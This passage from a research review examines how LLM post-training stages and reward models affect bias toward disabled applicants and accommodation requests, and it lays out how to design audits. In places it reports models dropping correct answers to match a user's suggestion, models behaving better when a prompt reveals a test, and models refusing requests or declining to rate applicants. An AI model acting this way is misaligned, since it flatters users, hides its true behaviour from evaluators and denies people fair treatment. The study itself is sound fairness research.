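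The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to the suggested one 11 times, and the tuned version about 5,950 times. The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because the base model had fewer correct answers to switch from. Among cases where the model either kept its correct answer or switched to the suggested one, the base model switched in 0.3% and the tuned model in 47%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 54% before tuning to 24% after.

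One objection is that tuning teaches models to follow instructions, so a tuned model might treat the cue as an order. Gupta and colleagues reply that only the user's suggestion resembles an instruction. Irrelevant facts and bad examples also swayed tuned models.

The researchers also tested whether the models' internal activity could distinguish the prompts on which the tuned model gave in from those on which it resisted, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the base models, the user's suggestion raised this score by 0.17, but five of the other cues raised it by an average of only 0.03. In the tuned models, both kinds of cue scored well above chance, at 0.83 for the suggestion and 0.73 for the others. Tuning therefore did more than make the models obey suggestions. But the researchers concede that it may have broadly changed how models use context, which would fit the hiring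 audit, where every detail of the candidate gained weight.

In the October follow-up, base models often followed plain-text hints, which weakens the case that tuning creates this susceptibility. A request for an accommodation also differs from all these cues because it doesn't point to a particular answer. A model could be easily swayed by "I think it's C" and still be unaffected by a note asking for captions.

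The Qwen exception complicates every comparison between base and tuned models. Qwen 2.5's developers used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this might explain the base model's unusual behavior, although they could not test this. If they are right, some base models already have part of the behavior that tuning produces, and comparing them with their tuned versions would understate the effect of tuning. Two of the ten pairs in the hiring audit come from Qwen 2.5.

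### Which stage of tuning is responsible?

A comparison between a base model and a finished one shows only the combined effect of every stage of post-training. Instruction tuning might create a penalty that preference tuning then reduces, or reinforcement learning might produce the whole penalty. An employer or regulator who wanted developers to fix the problem would need to know which stage caused it.

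Olmo's developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can test the stages separately. None of the three studies below measured disability.

| Measurement | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for older job applicants (Bone and colleagues) | 5.1 points | 10.1 points | 9.4 points | 9.3 points |
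| Odds of making a worker female, relative to the base model (Gadhia and colleagues) | 1 | 2.31 | 2.77 | 3.14 |
| Open-ended questions on which the model keeps repeating one answer (Vo and colleagues) | 17.8% | 35.8% | 46.2% | 51.5% |

In all three models, the largest change came with instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues found the same in the older OLMo 2, where instruction tuning raised the rate of giving in to misleading cues from 5.3% to 57.7%. But all of these models come from one developer, and another company's preference tuning could have a much larger effect.

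Base models also first learn to do such tasks during instruction tuning, so the objection about weak base models applies most strongly to the first step in each row. The ratio of the age penalty to the weight the model gave to matching skills was about a third higher after instruction tuning than before. By the end of post-training, it had returned to almost exactly its original level, because the later stages increased the weight on skills and slightly reduced the age penalty. (These comparisons are again calculated from the published figures.)

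Comparisons between the later stages avoid much of this difficulty because an instruction-tuned model can already follow the task. These comparisons show no consistent effect. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning made Olmo more likely to write about women and to give the same answer repeatedly, but it penalized older applicants slightly less.

The order and choice of stages may matter less than these differences suggest. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five post-training procedures on three base models and found that they led to similar social bias scores on most measures. Instruction tuning generally had the largest effect on scores for the most explicit measure of bias, while procedures ending in a form of reinforcement learning had a smaller effect. These standard bias tests may not predict how a model would treat a job application.

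### Reward models

Preference tuning often uses a *reward model*, which scores possible answers by imitating human preferences. Training then favors the high-scoring answers. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers that rejected disabled candidates or refused extensions, tuning would push the language model toward such answers, even if nobody intended it.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models, most of them in 2024, on questions designed to expose stereotypes. Each question describes a short scene with two people from different groups, and the model has to pick which of them did something. Sometimes the text gives the answer; otherwise, the only correct response is that nobody can tell. The questions covered nine kinds of disability label, including deafness, blindness, autism and mental illness.

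All seven reward models were less accurate on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. This is the most direct evidence here that a bias about disability could enter during preference tuning. But a wrong answer isn't always prejudiced, because a model can also lose points by saying the answer can't be determined even though the text clearly identifies the person. Elle did not use the reward models to tune a language model, so the effect on later decisions is unknown.

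Average scores can hide prejudice in reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypes about gender and profession, so the overall score was near zero. They did not report results for disability. Among 24 reward models, those that ranked higher on a standard quality test tended to avoid racial stereotypes more but gender stereotypes slightly less. A developer therefore can't assume that the top-ranked reward model will treat every group fairly.

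Their study also includes a test closer to requests for exceptions. The researchers gave five reward models pairs of excuses for the same situation, one reasonable and one not, and the models scored the reasonable excuse higher in 86% to 94% of pairs. Reward models can therefore usually distinguish good reasons from bad ones, which is necessary for encouraging sensible exceptions but not sufficient. A reward model could rate "I was in the hospital" as an excellent excuse and still prefer an answer that politely refuses the extension because the syllabus forbids it.

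A penalty that first appears during preference tuning could still originate in pretraining, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma differ systematically in the values they favor. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. If a reward model built on Llama scored disabled candidates lower, the cause could be the judgments of the people who rated the answers or the text used to pretrain Llama.

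## How to design a test that isolates the request and its cause

The experiments on training covered age, gender, race and disclosed disability, but none varied whether the applicant asked for an exception or accommodation. A direct test would first measure whether asking lowers an applicant's chances when nothing else about the applicant changes. If it does, the test would then trace the penalty to a stage of training. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods to study other biases.

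### Crossing disability with a request

To separate the effect of asking from the effect of being disabled, a researcher can make four versions of the same application: one with no added sentence, one that discloses a disability, one that makes a request, and one that does both. This is a *factorial design*, which covers every combination of the details under study. Suppose a screener shortlists the four versions at these invented rates:

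| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| No disability stated | 60% | 54% |
| Disability stated | 57% | 48% |

The status effect is −3 percentage points (57 − 60), and the request effect for someone who states no disability is −6 (54 − 60). If the two effects added up, the screener would shortlist 51% of the applications that contain both sentences. It shortlists 48%, and statisticians call this difference of −3 points the *interaction*. With the interaction included, the request effect for a disabled applicant is −9 (48 − 57).

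An experiment that compared only the 60% with the 48%, as the British wheelchair experiment in effect did, could not show what made up the 12-point loss.

Kamruzzaman and Kim compared two candidates who both answered "Yes, I have a disability or have had one in the past" and differed only in the race suggested by their names. The same design would show the request effect among disabled applicants if race were held constant and only one candidate made a request. The answer names no condition, so it doesn't hint at a particular need. A further version should name a condition that explains the request, because a screener might treat it as a good reason for asking, which would make the interaction between the request and the condition positive.

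The version with a request and no disability is the hardest to write, because the request has to be one that people make with or without a disability. A request for captions, for example, implies that the applicant is deaf. Rodgers and colleagues surveyed health system employees, including some who had made requests. Among those requesters, the most recent request was for a schedule change for 30% of those who had told their employer about a disability and 28% of those who had not. For equipment, the shares were 15% and 21%. A later start time or a second monitor would therefore be a natural choice.

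Adding a request also makes the application longer and means the applicant is asking for something. To control for both, the test can include a *placebo request* of equal length that doesn't ask the employer to change anything, such as a request to keep the application on file for similar jobs. If the screener shortlisted 58% of the applications with this placebo, then 2 of the 6 points in the example would come from adding text or asking for anything, and 4 from asking for a change. The placebo has to appear with and without a disability, which brings the design to six versions.

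Varying the cost of the request would help explain a penalty. The applicant could ask for a second monitor and add that they will bring their own, that it costs about $150, or that it costs about $1,500. A penalty that grew with the price would suggest that the model, like many employers, responds to expected cost, while a penalty that stayed the same even for the free monitor would suggest that it responds to being asked. Few real applicants quote prices in a cover letter, so a researcher might also compare requests to start 15 minutes late and two hours late.

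### How many applications the test needs

The number of trials depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let v be the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at a shortlisting rate of 60%. Let k be the number of versions in the comparison and δ the difference. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many independent trials:

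n = 7.85 × k × v / δ²

The 7.85 comes from the normal distribution and depends only on the power and the significance level. The status effect compares two versions, so detecting a 3-point effect takes 7.85 × 2 × 0.24 / 0.03², or about 4,200 trials per version. The interaction uses all four versions, each with its own random error, so detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 8,400 trials per version, or about 33,500 in total. Detecting the 6-point request effect takes only about 1,050 trials per version.

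These figures assume a different application in every trial. A paired design runs the same application through the screener with and without the request. It needs far fewer trials, because most strong applications succeed both times and most weak ones fail both times. Only the *discordant pairs*, in which the request changed the outcome, carry information about its effect.

Suppose the request turns a yes into a no for 6.5% of applications and a no into a yes for 3.5%, a net loss of 3 percentage points. Detecting that loss would take about 870 pairs, compared with 4,200 applications for each version in the unpaired design. If the two decisions differed in 20% of pairs instead of 10%, detecting the same net loss would take about 1,740 pairs.

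Small paired tests detect only extreme differences. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) calculated this limit for a preregistered study of how language models treat regional and religious groups in Iraq. One part will use 50 pairs of harmless questions to test whether models refuse to answer about one group more than another. If a model refused only one of the two questions in 30% of the pairs, they would have 15 pairs to analyze. The test would have 80% power only if about 84% of those pairs went the same way, compared with 65% in the example above.

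Running the same application many times does not replace writing more applications. If a researcher drew 42 pairs from each of 100 résumés, and the results for the same résumé had a correlation of 0.3, the 4,200 pairs would provide only as much information as about 316 independent pairs (4,200 divided by 1 + 41 × 0.3). Repeated runs still help average out the randomness in a model's answers.

Pairing also works for the interaction if the researcher tests all four versions of every application. For each application, the researcher subtracts the request effect without a disability from the request effect with one. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan a similar calculation to test whether differences in refusals are larger in Iraqi dialect than in standard Arabic. They will then use a *sign-flip test*. If there were no interaction, each application's result would be as likely to be positive as negative,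 so a computer can flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the average is at least as large as the real one.

### Measuring the grant decision and the score separately

A researcher needs to record both whether the model grants the request and how it scores something that the request has no bearing on. The grant rate alone is not enough, because a model could grant almost every request and still mark down the people who made them, or refuse nearly every request without marking anyone down.

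The shortlisting rate alone can't establish a spillover penalty, because an employer that opens at eight has an obvious reason to hesitate over someone who wants to start at ten. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that would suit this test. It had models rate applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5 on professionalism, experience and fit, and then on whether the school district should hire them. A request for a later start might reasonably affect the rating for fit, but it shouldn't affect the rating for experience.

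The test should collect the decision on the request and the applicant's score in separate sessions, because refusing a request might lead the model to give a lower score that is consistent with the refusal. A third session could collect both together, since some employers' systems will work that way.

A yes-or-no question is too crude for the grant decision because some replies are neither. Intuit's reply to D.K., for example, pointed her to a substitute. In their study of gender, Gadhia and colleagues had the model write open-ended stories instead of making forced choices. A model could also draft the reply to an applicant, and human coders who don't know which version they are reading could classify it as a grant, a substitute, a demand for documents or a refusal.

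### Tracing a penalty to its source

Five methods could help to find the cause of a request penalty, and each depends on an assumption that might be wrong.

| Method | What it can identify | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testing matched pairs | The combined effect of all post-training | The base model does the task well enough to show a penalty |
| Testing a copy from each training stage | When the penalty appears or grows | The stage is responsible, not its particular data or an earlier stage |
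| Cross-tuning | Whether the penalty follows the base model or the tuning data | Different base models learn the same things from the same data |
| Adding or removing tuning examples | Whether those examples cause the penalty | No other examples teach the same behavior |
| Scoring replies with a reward model | Whether preference tuning would encourage refusals | The scores reflect the preference data, and training follows the scores |

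Matched pairs are the obvious place to start, because they require no new training, but they can't separate the stages.

Testing a copy of the model from each training stage is more informative, but only possible if the developer has published the copies. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, shows that identifying the stage where a behavior appears does not explain the behavior. A user announces that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral model would give heads and tails equal probability. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3.1 32B, a strong bias toward the harmless task appeared at the preference tuning stage. The Think version of Olmo 3 32B went through the same sequence of stages but stayed close to the base model throughout.

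The Instruct preference data ranked chat answers, while the Think preference data contrasted the work of strong and weak reasoners on reasoning tasks. Nguyen concludes that the tilt probably came from the data on how an assistant should behave, not from preference tuning itself. If a request penalty appeared at the same stage, a researcher would need to check what the preference data rewarded before blaming preference tuning.

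The effects seen after one training stage can also come from the stage before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* addresses this by comparing versions of the same base models trained in different orders. Every model began with instruction tuning. Some stopped there, and others went on to preference tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. Models that finished with reinforcement learning exaggerated the slant of their training data least.

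Cross-tuning would show whether a request penalty depends on the base model, as the reasoning biases mostly did in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues. It would not show whether the pretraining text contained such a penalty.

### Changing the tuning examples

The most convincing evidence about tuning would come from retraining models on altered data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* offers a template. The researchers took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then tested the models on the training questions, in their original wording, and on questions the training had not covered.

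A test could do the same with accommodation requests, using answers in which an assistant grants or refuses them. If the examples affect the penalty, it should change steadily as the share of refusals rises. The test requests should differ from those in the training data, because a model can learn to grant extensions without learning anything about captions. In the survey experiment, the effect carried over to new questions, but it was weaker and leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

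Trying to remove a penalty is a less reliable way to find its cause. When models already leaned toward one party, further instruction tuning on roughly balanced answers made them neutral. But preference tuning on balanced answers left them close to where they started, and strongly slanted models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. So even if balanced examples failed to remove a request penalty, the original examples could still have caused it.

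*Value Drifts* (2025) found that widely used preference datasets barely changed the values that models had acquired in instruction tuning, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Synthetic pairs with a larger difference in values changed the models' values considerably. If a researcher used an ordinary dataset and found no effect on requests, the result would therefore apply to that dataset, not to preference tuning in general. A proper test needs pairs in which one answer grants the request and the other refuses it.

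Some of the influence may also come from examples that never mention a request. In the survey experiment, smaller models picked up a larger model's political leaning by training on its answers to ordinary tasks, none of which asked for opinions. Developers often tune models on answers written by other models. Deleting every example about accommodations would not remove a penalty learned this way. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo's instruction data for the source of the model's favorite answers and could trace only a small fraction of them to a particular example.

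### Scoring replies with a reward model

Testing a reward model takes less work, because it can score existing text. A researcher would write two replies to the same request, one granting it and one refusing it, with the same length and tone. The difference in scores shows which decision the reward model favors. Repeating the comparison with and without a stated disability would show whether disability status affects that difference.

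The score difference can be converted into an expected change in behavior. In theory, reinforcement learning with a reward model changes the probability of each reply y to a prompt x as follows:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y)

Here β sets how strongly training follows the reward instead of staying close to the original model. Suppose the original model grants 60% of requests, so the odds of a grant are 1.5 to 1. If refusals score 0.5 points higher and β is 1, training multiplies those odds by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. The new odds are 0.91 to 1, so the model would grant about 48% of requests. Real training only approximates this formula, so the researcher would still have to test the finished model.

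A preference for refusals might come from a reward model's pretraining rather than from the people who judged the answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data. The Llama version ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference judgments, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 or more judgments largely removed it, but a gap between Qwen and the other two remained.

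To test whether a reward model's preference for refusing extensions comes from its training judgments or its base model, a researcher can train reward models from several base models on the same judgments. If all of them favor refusing extensions, the judgments are the more likely source. If only the one built on Llama does, the researcher should examine Llama first.

### Making base models comparable

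Base models need a different kind of prompt. In the survey experiment, the three base models picked the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions before any tuning, so the researchers rightly did not treat these answers as opinions.

A few worked examples in the prompt can help. Each would show two applicants and a completed decision, and the model would then continue the pattern for a new pair. The better-qualified applicant should win in every example and come first in half of them. No example should mention a disability or a request, since that would show the model how to treat one. The tuned model should get the same text, and the researcher should repeat the test with several sets of examples in case one set affects the result.

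Probabilities are also more informative than the single answer a model prints. Suppose a base model gives "1" a probability of 30% and "2" a probability of 20%, with the rest going to other words. Counting only the two valid answers, applicant 1 has a 60% chance. Averaging the chance of the applicant with the request over both orders separates the effect of the request from a preference for the first position. If that applicant has a 60% chance when listed first and 40% when listed second, the average is 50%, and the model is only favoring the first position. If the chances are 60% and 36%, the average is 48%, a small penalty.

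Nguyen used this approach, adding up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer and balancing the order of the tasks and the side of the coin. Researchers should also report the total probability of the valid answers, because a model that gave "1" 0.3% and "2" 0.2% would produce the same 60% but would rarely give a valid answer. Wang and colleagues left the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B out of their hiring audit because it needed too many attempts to give valid answers.

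A model can give a valid answer by guessing, so the test needs a minimum for how often each model chooses an obviously better applicant. The researcher would check this before looking at any effect of the request. Alseelawi and Aljumaily use a similar rule for their questions about stereotypes. If a model answers fewer than 80% correctly when the text states the answer, they will report its results on the ambiguous versions as uninterpretable. A similar rule for hiring would probably exclude many of the base models that Wang and colleagues tested, because those models' choices had almost no relation to qualifications.

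Excluding the models that fail may leave only the base models that already learned assistant-like behavior in pretraining, as Gupta and colleagues suspect of Qwen 2.5. Reporting results for every model, and marking the ones that failed, would let readers judge how much the exclusion affects them.

### Writing the applications

Invented applications are convenient, but a model that writes them can add stereotypes. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write résumés as part of an audit and found racial and gender stereotypes in them. If a model wrote weaker work histories for applicants who ask for a later start, a screener could score those applicants lower because of their work histories, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the lower scores to the request.

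Gaebler and colleagues tested language models on edited versions of real job applications. According to an earlier version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, they obtained the résumés and recorded interviews of 801 people who had applied to teach in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and other details to suggest a different race or gender, and removed information that might contradict the change. The models slightly favored women and applicants who weren't white. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training is the reason, but they could not check because they tested only finished models.

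They also confirmed that the models detected the changes. In separate sessions, they had each model state the applicant's race and gender, and the rate of correct answers was usually above 90%. This check would be even more important in a test of requests. If the model often classified an applicant who asked for a second monitor as disabled, the version meant to isolate the request would also include the effect of perceived disability, and the researcher would have to find another request.

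*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate applications in two phases. A language model first writes résumés without identity information, for both qualified and unqualified applicants. It then adds personal details to each résumé, with instructions to keep the qualifications the same. Including unqualified applicants makes it possible to detect an undeserved bonus as well as a penalty. The paper also recommends using models from different companies to write and score the résumés, in case a model favors its own style.

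Their own example shows how easily such a test can go wrong. It uses nine altered versions of each résumé. Six signal a disability, but all six also change something else, such as age, gender or languages. One version that showed a borderline effect described an older, disabled woman, while the original described a young man with no disability, so the test can't show whether age, gender or disability was responsible.

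The method's check on qualifications is also flawed, because it measures how much the added details change a résumé's match with the job using the same score as the ranking system under test. A large change could mean either that the writing model altered the qualifications or that the ranking system is biased. A test of requests can avoid this problem by inserting a fixed sentence into an otherwise identical application, since there is then no rewriting to check.

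### Prompts that reveal the test

A model may behave better if the prompt makes the purpose of the test obvious. Alseelawi and Aljumaily found that three of their own draft questions told the model to do what they were trying to measure, such as "presenting both sides." They now ban any mention of balance, neutrality or equal treatment. A prompt for the request test should likewise leave out fairness, disability law and accommodation policy, unless the researcher is testing their effect.

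The applications can also reveal that the system is being tested. Some of the models that Yashwant and colleagues used to write résumés stopped to confirm that the work was for a legitimate bias audit. A screener that saw two applications identical except for a request could easily infer that they were part of one too. The matched versions should therefore go into separate sessions. If the system has to compare applicants, each version should appear among different rivals, like the disguised bundles in Lukk's study of appeals for money.

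Tests that compare applicants should also let the system declare a tie, because a forced choice between near-identical applicants can make a tiny preference look large. Scoring applications one at a time avoids forced choices, but a system that ranks applicants in practice should also be tested on rankings.

For each version, the researcher should also count the answers that the software can't interpret. If a mention of disability made a model more likely to refuse to rate an applicant, dropping those cases would hide part of the effect. The supplemental material to the study by Gaebler and colleagues reports that Mixtral 8x7B gave unusable answers in nearly a quarter of cases, although most of the models almost never did.

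### Many comparisons and changes in wording

A study of three effects in ten models, each acting as a screener, a grader and an approver, would involve 90 tests. Even if requests had no effect, four or five tests would probably be significant at the 5% level. One remedy is to choose a few main hypotheses in advance, such as the request effect for each of the ten models acting as a screener. Under Holm's correction, which Alseelawi and Aljumaily use, the smallest of the ten p-values would have to be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on. Planning for the 0.005 limit would take about 70% more trials than calculated earlier.

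Alseelawi and Aljumaily also plan to run their study twice on each model and will count a result as supported only if it is significant both times. This protects against chance in the model's answers, but a badly written question would give the same wrong result twice. One of the authors reviewed their first 25 sets of questions and found that 24 needed correction. One scenario sounded natural for only one of the groups it compared, just as a request for captions sounds natural only from someone who has trouble hearing.

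In a large study, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. Yashwant and colleagues found a statistically significant change of 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within their acceptable limit of 0.02. Researchers should decide before the test how large an effect of the request would matter, and report the size of the effect along with its significance.

Finally, the wording of the prompt or the request may affect the result. Gaebler and colleagues varied their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back, which replaced "teacher" with "educator," for example. The race and gender effects in GPT-3.5 changed only a little. Results were much less stable when Vo and colleagues placed the same question in 30 everyday situations. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences remained.

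A test of requests should use dozens of wordings, from "Could I start at ten?" to a formal paragraph, and treat them as a sample of what real applicants might write. Averaging the results across wordings would estimate the penalty that a typical applicant faces. The variation between wordings would show whether applicants could avoid the penalty by phrasing the request differently.
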